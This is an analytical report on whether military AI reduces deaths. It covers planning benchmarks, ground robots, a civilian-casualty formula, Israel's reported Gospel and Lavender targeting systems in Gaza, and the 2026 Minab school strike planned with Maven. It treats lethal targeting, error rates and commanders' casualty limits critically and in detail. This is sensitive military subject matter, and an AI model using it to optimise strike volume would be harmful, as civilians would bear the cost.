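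Current models are far better than GPT-4, but they still leave out things a planner needs. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out its tasks, limits and assumptions before drafting a plan. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief, which another model marked against a checklist written by military planners. The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that a planner would have to infer. Most failures were omissions, which are dangerous because a brief that leaves out the question of whether a bridge can carry tanks reads just as well as one that includes it. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison,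 so people might do no better.

Planners may gain more from using AI to test a plan than to write one. Officers of a US Army brigade told the Modern War Institute that AI "took a back seat" when they developed courses of action. They used it to generate questions about their plans, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main force breaks through thirty minutes early. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* reports that 32 officers at the Army's staff college tested their plans in an AI-run wargame and completed nine turns in a day instead of about two. More turns give a staff more chances to find serious flaws before carrying out a plan, though the exercise didn't measure whether the officers found any.

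Seck (2026) reported in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations command, credited an AI tool with saving "a lot of aircraft" in the Iran campaign. To estimate the number of lives saved, one would need to know how many aircraft the force would have lost without the tool and how many crew members would have died.

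### An enemy who reacts

A simulation can predict losses accurately only if its enemy behaves realistically. In the Swedish program, the attackers keep to fixed routes whatever happens to them, and terrain and weather don't affect the fighting. The best placement for seven platoons puts five of them in one box. A real attacker whose drone spotted them there might take another road. In the StarCraft test, most of the enemy waits in fixed positions at the river crossings. The Swedish program's loss tables are based on past wars, which are probably a poor guide to the effects of small drones.

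Designers can respond by testing each plan against many enemy plans and running the program again as the battle changes. Human staffs also make assumptions about the enemy, and they have time to test fewer of them. But testing a plan against a thousand simulated enemies reveals little if they all behave alike. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame and found that the models' simulated players behaved much the same even when told to be a "pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". Newer models may play such roles better. Language models also tend to escalate, which is another reason not to treat them as realistic opponents.

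The enemy can buy the same software. If both sides get better at finding weak points, their advantages may cancel out while the fighting gets deadlier. Gains that don't depend on outwitting the enemy would remain. For example, planning software that keeps a column out of its own side's minefield saves lives whatever software the enemy has.

### Robots and medical care

The most direct way to spare a soldier is to send a machine instead. Ukrainian units use small ground robots to carry ammunition and water to forward positions and to bring back the wounded, because drones attack the trucks and stretcher parties that would otherwise make these trips. People drive most of the robots by remote control, so AI matters mainly when jamming cuts the radio link and the robot has to navigate on its own.

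The number of robot trips doesn't measure how many lives they save. Suppose one supply run in 100 ends with an attack that kills both people in the truck. Using robots for 1,000 such runs would then save about 20 lives. Robots save fewer lives if commanders mostly use them for runs they would never have ordered people to make, or if they send the spared drivers to the trenches. A steady supply of water and ammunition can also keep infantry in an exposed position that they would otherwise have had to abandon. Even so, it is clear how robots can save lives on supply runs, and this doesn't depend on predicting what an enemy commander will do.

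Evacuation by robot is harder to judge. A wounded soldier may lie on the robot for a long time without a medic, but the alternative may be to wait for darkness or to risk the lives of four stretcher-bearers to save one person.

Better allocation of medical care could also save lives. In 2009 the US defence secretary ordered that helicopters get critically wounded troops in Afghanistan to treatment within an hour. The share of casualties who died fell afterwards, although treatment was improving at the same time. Software could help by matching wounded people to helicopters, blood and available surgeons, especially when hundreds arrive in a day. It can't help much if there are no surgeons left, or if enemy drones make flying impossible.

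The result also depends on what the optimiser is set to maximise. If the goal is to return as many soldiers as possible to duty, it would rank a broken finger ahead of a chest wound. The law requires medics to decide whom to treat first by medical urgency alone, even when some of the wounded are enemies. An optimiser that follows this rule could save lives on both sides, and the benefit would remain if the enemy copied it.

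### Would wars be shorter?

Supporters also argue that better planning could save lives by ending wars sooner. Whether it does depends on the daily death toll as well as the war's length. Suppose a war would kill 100 people a day for 200 days, or 20,000 in all. If faster planning doubles the daily toll, the war has to end in fewer than 100 days to save lives. It would kill 16,000 people if it lasted 80 days, but 24,000 if it lasted 120. Long wars also kill through hunger, disease and the collapse of hospitals, so shortening one may save more lives than battlefield deaths alone would show.

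The argument's weak point is its assumption that winning battles ends wars. American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, but the fighting in Iraq went on for years. The 2026 campaign against Iran lasted more than five weeks, despite the rapid strikes of its first day. A government gives in when it thinks fighting on would be worse, and tactical defeats are only part of that judgement.

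The argument that better planning shortens wars is stronger when the aim is limited. In 1991, after weeks of bombing, a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign and then stopped. Better planning could also help a defender, as in the Swedish program, and a government that expects its invasion to fail quickly may not invade. But if two evenly matched armies both become harder to surprise, they could end up in a longer stalemate.

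### When war costs one side little

Fear of losing soldiers helps keep governments from going to war. If robots and better plans reduce those losses, leaders may fight more often, and the total number of deaths could rise even if each war kills fewer of their own people. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, and it's hard to imagine every member agreeing to the campaign if it had meant thousands of NATO deaths.

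One reply is that the same reasoning would also be an argument against body armour and field hospitals. Few people think a government should keep its soldiers vulnerable to restrain itself. Another is that some wars are worth fighting. NATO's supporters say its 1999 campaign stopped the expulsion of Kosovo's Albanians. Heavy losses also don't reliably restrain governments, since Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous casualties.

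These replies are good reasons to protect soldiers, but they don't rule out that low losses affect the decision to fight. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without Congress's approval. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little danger of casualties. Legislators could close that loophole by requiring a vote whenever their country's forces carry out sustained attacks abroad, even if no soldiers of their own are at risk.

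## What happens to the death toll when AI multiplies targets?

A government that loses few soldiers may fight more wars, and an army that finds targets easily may carry out more strikes. Total civilian deaths can then rise even if each strike is safer for civilians. Debate about this effect has mostly focused on Gaza, where Israel used AI to propose targets much faster than analysts could find them by hand.

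### More strikes, each one safer

A short formula gives the expected number of civilian deaths in a bombing campaign:

N × [e × m + (1 − e) × c]

N is the number of strikes, and e is the share of them aimed at a wrong target. A strike on a wrong target kills m civilians on average, and a strike on a correct target kills c.

Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes and picks the wrong target in ten of them. If each mistaken strike kills five civilians and each correct strike kills one, 50 civilians die in the mistaken strikes and 90 in the correct ones, for a total of 140. The air force then buys software that cuts the share of wrong targets to 5 percent but also supplies enough targets for 500 strikes. Now 125 civilians die in the mistaken strikes and 475 in the correct ones, for a total of 600.

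The software cut the average number of civilian deaths per strike from 1.4 to 1.2, but a rise of about 17 percent in the number of strikes would cancel that gain. Even software that never picked a wrong target could offset a rise of at most 40 percent, because bystanders die at correct targets too. The table shows some variations, all assuming five deaths per mistaken strike.

| Campaign | Strikes | Wrong targets | Civilian deaths per correct strike | Expected civilian deaths |
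|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 100 | 10% | 1 | 140 |
| Half the errors, slightly more strikes | 117 | 5% | 1 | 140 |
| Half the errors, five times the strikes | 500 | 5% | 1 | 600 |
| No errors, five times the strikes | 500 | 0% | 1 | 500 |
| No software, targets bombed at home | 100 | 10% | 4 | 410 |
| No errors, targets bombed at home | 100 | 0% | 4 | 400 |

In the last two rows, the air force bombs each man at home with four relatives. The relatives die whether or not he is a fighter, so even perfect identification lowers the death toll by only ten. Better target lists therefore save few civilians when an air force bombs people at home.

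In a real war, the terms of the formula affect each other. Officers who have to check five times as many targets have less time for each, so the share of wrong targets may rise. But a commander with a long list can more easily skip targets that have families nearby. N should also cover the whole war, because software that only finds the same targets sooner makes deaths happen earlier without adding any. And if air strikes replace a ground assault that would have killed more civilians, the total can fall even though N rises.

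The Somali records described earlier show that even if deaths per strike had stayed the same after Maven arrived, the extra strikes alone would have produced roughly two-thirds of the rise in reported civilian deaths.

### What the Gospel and Lavender reportedly did

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it produced 100 targets in a day during the Gaza war of May 2021, whereas the military had previously produced 50 per year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that these figures count proposed targets, not strikes. A lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government gave a lower estimate of about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, which would still be far faster than before.

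By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said the AI system, called the Gospel, helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Outsiders can't tell how many of the targets came from software. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when or where the military used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

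The most detailed account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned from data about known members and looked for similar people. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes such a "target machine" and gives examples of suspicious features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses, though people who have fled their homes do this too.

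Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list held 37,000 names. About two weeks into the war, according to the testimony, the army let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. That check catches some errors, but it misses any male civilian listed by mistake.

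Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the listed men and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. Officers said the army used unguided bombs on low-ranking targets to save expensive ones, and the unguided bombs often brought down the whole house. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

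Two of the sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter in the first weeks, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The US general Peter Gersten said that in the war against Islamic State, the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero civilian deaths. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

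The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this. In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, it said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must verify each target independently, that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. According to Space War, a spokesman added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target.

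Some of these statements are compatible with the officers' testimony, since a database can contain scores and a unit under pressure can reduce a required check to 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that what matters is what people do after the machine's first pass. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

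*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but notes that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

### What a 10 percent error can mean

The officers said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. That could mean 10 percent of the people it screened or 10 percent of the people on its list, and the first would be far more people.

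Suppose software screens 100,000 people, of whom 3,000 are fighters and 97,000 are civilians. It finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 10 percent of the civilians, so its list has 2,700 fighters and 9,700 civilians. Only 22 percent of the 12,400 people listed are fighters, even though the software is right about 90 percent of each group, because civilians far outnumber fighters in the population it screens.

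If instead 10 percent of the list is wrong, a list with the same 2,700 fighters has only 300 other people on it. To be that accurate, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 320.

Lavender's reported accuracy of about 90 percent applies to the people on its list. According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff got the figure by checking a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had already selected. It doesn't mean that the system wrongly flagged 10 percent of Gaza's civilians. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so that would have put more than 200,000 civilians on the list, and the list was smaller than that.

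An error rate of 10 percent on a list of 37,000 means that 3,700 people were wrongly listed. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, takes the figure to mean that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues more generally in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that even a low error rate endangers thousands of people when software produces targets this fast. The 3,700 is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

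The share of wrong names may also have been higher than the sample suggested. One officer said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores. If 10 percent of the first 20,000 names on a list are wrong, and officers then add 17,000 lower-scoring names of which 30 percent are wrong, 19 percent of the whole list is wrong, but a sample taken before the additions would not show the increase.

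The result also depends on what the staff counted as correct. They reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's police and civil defence as well as an armed wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

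Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, say that Lavender used "positive-unlabeled learning", in which developers have examples of known members and a much larger group of people whose status they don't know. Without a set of confirmed civilians, it is hard to measure how often such a system flags civilians by mistake.

The software can track the wrong person even when the name on the list is correct. If a fighter gives his phone to his brother, for example, it may track the brother to his home. One officer said most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way, and checking the names on the list would not reveal them.

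The same officer still trusted the system more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, since nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts doing the same work by hand in those weeks. But analysts working by hand would have produced a much shorter list.

### The limits that commanders set

Later reporting puts more weight on commanders' orders than on the software. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a fighter of the lowest rank. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had approved many strikes only after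 concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten.

That order raised two terms of the formula by making many more people eligible as targets and allowing more bystander deaths per target. About two weeks later, according to +972 Magazine, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's list.

Two Israeli strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, show how much the rules mattered. When Israel bombed his home in 2014, it first telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including him. In October 2023, it bombed a house he was visiting without warning and killed him and 20 of his relatives, including a two-month-old baby. Israel had identified the right man both times, so a more accurate list would not have saved his relatives.

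Officers also had poor estimates of how many civilians a strike would kill. Kingsley reported that the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, estimated from phone use how many residents had left each one, and assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit a house in Zeitoun, a largely empty district of Gaza City. By this formula, only a handful of civilians would have remained in the house. But 52 people were sheltering there, and at least 42 died, by the count of two brothers who survived. Gaza's phone network had failed a few hours earlier, so tracing the residents' phones might also have made the house look empty.

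Lavender plays a smaller part in Kingsley's account. Soldiers and officials described it as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, some of them out of date. Some officers confirmed a target only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing, but three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

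The later fall in munitions use also suggests that orders mattered more than the software. From November 2023 the leadership tightened the limits and began to save ammunition. The army used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in Gaza in October and November, but fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. It still had its software, so the software alone was not enough to keep up the early pace. Part of the fall may have come about because most people in Gaza had fled their homes by then and many homes were in ruins, which made it harder for automated systems to link a person to a house.

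Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* similarly argues that AI amplified existing failures in Israeli doctrine and practice but did not cause the death toll. It cites Israeli military data indicating that 83 percent of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians. That figure covers all Israeli killings, so it can't show how many died in strikes that software proposed.

### When every strike is lawful

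Even if Lavender had made no mistakes and every strike had been proportionate, AI could still make a war much more destructive, according to two Israeli legal scholars, Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany. The laws of war don't require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have usually attacked far fewer than the law allowed, out of mercy, for practical reasons or because they couldn't find the rest.

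According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 over an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when the convoy came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because people might be in the houses nearby. No vehicles were exploding, and 15 minutes later a gunship destroyed the firing positions.

Shany and Shereshevsky first made the argument in 2025 about autonomous weapons, which armies might program to attack every lawful target they find. At the time, they thought it generally did not apply to decision-support software, because an officer can still decline to strike. Shereshevsky's newer version, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), is about the volume of targets. It contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that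 finds 50 a day. An army that could never find most of its lawful targets did not have to decide whether to spare them. Once software finds them, only moral and practical reasons for restraint remain, and these are weakest when the two sides hate each other.

Shereshevsky says this argument rests on theory rather than data. It doesn't depend on officers trusting the software too much, and his own experiment makes him doubt that they do. Gaza offers some support for the argument. Before the war, Israel did not routinely track junior fighters, and a senior officer told +972 Magazine that the army developed Lavender to find them.

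One remedy Shereshevsky and Shany suggest is a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if it would kill more than a fixed number of civilians, or it could permit these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky sees two difficulties. States would have to agree on what counts as high value, and the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians, since a fighter with enough civilians nearby would be safe from attack.

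A third difficulty is that a limit on civilian deaths per strike doesn't limit the number of strikes. If the limit were two civilians, 500 strikes could lawfully kill 1,000. A cap on the total would deal with that. On 8 October 2023, Israel's high command ordered that strikes in Gaza could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day, but it dropped the limit two days later. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, told The New York Times that officers might have read the number as a quota to fill. A much lower cap would still be useful, because commanders would have to choose which targets were worth the deaths.

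### Would Gaza have suffered less without AI?

Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army fighting an enemy it hates would destroy less without such software. The best evidence that it would comes from Israel's supply of targets. Israel entered the war with a database that analysts had vetted over years, and the air force went through much of it within days. A Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald found that the Gospel then quickly supplied hundreds of new targets, which let the campaign continue uninterrupted. Without the Gospel, the air force might have had to slow down while analysts looked for more.

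That assumes Israel would have waited for vetted targets. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from Turkey's state broadcaster, summarises a later +972 investigation that casts doubt on this. Two days into the bombing, the military chief told the cabinet that his forces had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000. The chief replied that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. If this is accurate, AI removed a shortage of approved targets that had been holding the bombing back, but Netanyahu was also willing to bomb without approved targets.

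Amy Neustein, in an opinion piece summarised in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, argues that doing without AI could have made things worse. Israel was under pressure to free more than 240 hostages and finish the war quickly. With only human analysts, she writes, it might have relied more on conventional and less precise methods. Her argument is plausible for strikes on rocket launchers or command posts but weaker for strikes on junior fighters. Israel had not routinely tracked these fighters before and, according to the officers, killed them by dropping unguided bombs on their homes.

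The testimony also conflicts on when the army was bombing junior fighters. One officer told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of their homes lasted only a week or two, but others said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war. If both are right, much of that bombing came before that approval. Another officer said the permissive rules for such strikes lasted for most of his service, which would give Lavender a larger role.

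AI may also have made the bombing easier to justify. The journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, argues that AI let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of an attack on specific, data-driven targets. An army with a file on each house can defend its strikes to its lawyers and allies one at a time, rather than having to defend flattening a district without a target list.

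To measure the software's effect, investigators would need to know which targets it proposed and who died in each strike. Kingsley found that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it killed, even in its own reviews. According to TRT Haber's summary, the military also recorded as a "terrorist" anyone who was killed after the software flagged them, which would hide the software's mistakes from the people running it.

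## Why did an AI-assisted process strike a school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, and a US database still listed it as part of the base. The error was years old by the time the record reached the Maven Smart System. It is still unclear why nobody had corrected the error and whether relying on Maven made it harder to catch.

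Outsiders can check some of the evidence, including satellite pictures of the site and the names of the dead. Accounts of decisions inside the US military come almost entirely from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

### How the record went wrong

In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, dates the last of the dividing walls to 2017. It also describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

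The school operated openly. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that it had a website, and that archived copies of the site place the school beside the Guard compound. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and wrote a remark about it in a digital tool that had no link to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official store of target records. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the record. This account comes from people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg for the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

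MIDB dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter updates by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB could not meet current needs. A more automated replacement called MARS is years late. Under Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and the No Strike List. Checking a proposed target against the No Strike List therefore relies on the same ageing database as the target itself.

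Most accounts blame outdated intelligence, but they differ on how old it was. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years, which would date it to about 2019. The playground was already visible by then, so if that report is right, the imagery showed a school and the label was outdated. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old, so it may have predated the fence.

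### The rush for targets

Pentagon officials had orders to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets in the last stage before the war. Analysts first updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left many fixed sites, including the one in Minab, for later.

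Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that users should update the Iranian records before relying on them. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that commanders who wanted to move quickly set these warnings aside. Two of CNN's sources attributed the decision to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Bloomberg's sources, officials directly involved in the inquiry, said that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing target lists and checking how each target served the operation's aims, but with Maven they did much of that work in minutes. The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the system's AI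 and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

CNN reported that commanders ignored warnings, while Bloomberg reported that staff relied on Maven for warnings it didn't give. Both accounts could be true if the alerts reached senior officers but did not appear on the screens of the staff who worked in Maven. The published accounts don't establish which officers saw an alert about this site.

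Nobody from Central Command's civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. The officials also blamed a decision to keep the team out of planning. Its reviews had become routine, though they were never mandatory. Central Command later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

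Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that nobody has established whether the command ordered formal target vetting. In this step, which US doctrine makes optional for commanders, officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement over what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

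### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a school day. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children early, according to the Associated Press in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At 10:15 Iranian state media announced that schools nationwide were closing. One father who came for his ten-year-old son offered two younger relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. The ten-year-old's father heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

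Bloomberg's investigation found that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not confirm how many weapons struck the school, but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

Iran now puts the death toll at 168, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state media report from 22 November. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The adults it identified include 26 school staff and five parents.

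Earlier figures differ. Doctors at the local hospital estimated that evening they had at least 108 bodies, and Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March. Some later reports cite Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, but the 168 may be the total number of dead, mistaken for the number of children.

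### What the governments and the UN have said

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in June that he didn't think the United States had done it, and in July conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base.

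An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the inquiry, and its report reached Cooper's command in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had not released it by early December. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month.

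The secrecy may also have kept other officers from learning from the mistake. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the inquiry's findings from interviews, while commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. By early July, nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review, but one of Cohen's sources said the two could have run at the same time.

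On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It found no sign of military use at the school. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack and said US forces had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding. Iran says it has since begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

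According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without properly verifying it. This claim is missing from the CNN and Bloomberg reports. If the mission is right, planners had another reason to choose the site besides the old database entry.

### Whether to blame the AI

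Palantir denies that Maven was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect more of such software than the contract promises. Palantir may therefore be right about the contract and still leave a safety problem, because an officer who thinks the software is checking the data has less reason to check it himself.

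In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) went further in March, saying that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. His sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built the target lists over many years. He argued that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. His article appeared before the reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on Maven, which don't contradict his point about where the error began.

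In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) blames a badly designed process for choosing targets and argues that it matters little whether AI was involved. After earlier terrible targeting mistakes in Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021, the United States worked out how to prevent such mistakes. Before Hegseth's cuts, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and told its forces to use AI for that purpose. In her view, the military already had the tools to use AI responsibly but lacked the commitment.

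An older case supports her, because planners made much the same kind of mistake without Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the American account, planners had marked the wrong building on the map as a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there.

Crootof expects AI to spread the effects of bad data faster and to give people too much confidence in the results. She doesn't think having a human in the loop solves the problem, because people tend to defer to machines. One of her examples is the Vincennes, whose combat system, she says, mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. That contradicts the account by Kahn and colleagues given earlier, so the case is weak evidence for either view.

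Her distinction between the process and the AI is harder to maintain if Bloomberg's sources are right, because Maven had become part of the process. It was used between the original intelligence and the later reviews, and it shortened the time staff spent on each target. Without it, planners might have had to choose fewer targets for the first day and might have left out the Minab site. But they might well have chosen the site anyway, because the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list.

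Crootof also wants a way to compensate victims of wartime accidents and hold governments accountable for them. She writes that war crimes generally require wilful conduct, and that even someone accused of recklessness can argue in court that accidents happen in war. That argument is weaker for the Minab strike if commanders were explicitly warned that a record was old and went ahead anyway than if they never learned it was old.

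After the strike, Palantir added software to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software had already caught some anomalies. Supporters of military AI can cite this as evidence that software could have saved the children, though critics can reply that the Pentagon used Maven to plan a very large attack before this check was in place.

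### What would have prevented it

The change detection that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed might have helped, depending on which earlier image it used. It should have picked out the new wall and the separate entrance if it used an image from 2013, but it might have found nothing important if it used one from 2019, because the site was already a school by then. Albergotti's sources said that computer vision for comparing images was available, but that reviewers would normally request it only after noticing something odd. Nobody has said whether they requested it for Minab.

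Checking the label against public information looks more promising, since it doesn't depend on the age of the old picture. Software could look up each target on a public map and alert an analyst when the map labels a supposed naval building as a school. Some targeting experts suggested this to Bloomberg in June. The check would miss a school that wasn't on any map or listing, but the Minab school had a website.

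The military already had a check on the age of its data, but it failed because commanders could ignore it. A stricter version would block a strike on a fixed site until someone had examined a recent image. If hundreds of records were out of date, commanders would object that the block could remove much of the opening attack. But analysts had updated the most threatening targets first, so many of the blocked strikes could have waited. The buildings would still be there later, although the people and equipment inside could leave once the war started.

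In a human civilian-harm review, a specialist would have mapped the civilians around the target and looked for less dangerous ways to attack it. The inquiry's officials were unsure whether this would have exposed the error. Several earlier reviews had not led to a correction, so another might have failed too. Still, a specialist looking for civilians near the base would have had good reason to ask about a building with a playground less than 100 yards away. One person could hardly have done such a review for 1,000 targets.

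The record had stayed wrong through years of peace, so a slower tempo would not necessarily have led anyone to correct it. A complete update is also very slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, analysts took more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there. Delaying the attack on Minab by even a day would probably have saved the children, but only because Iran happened to have closed its schools by then.

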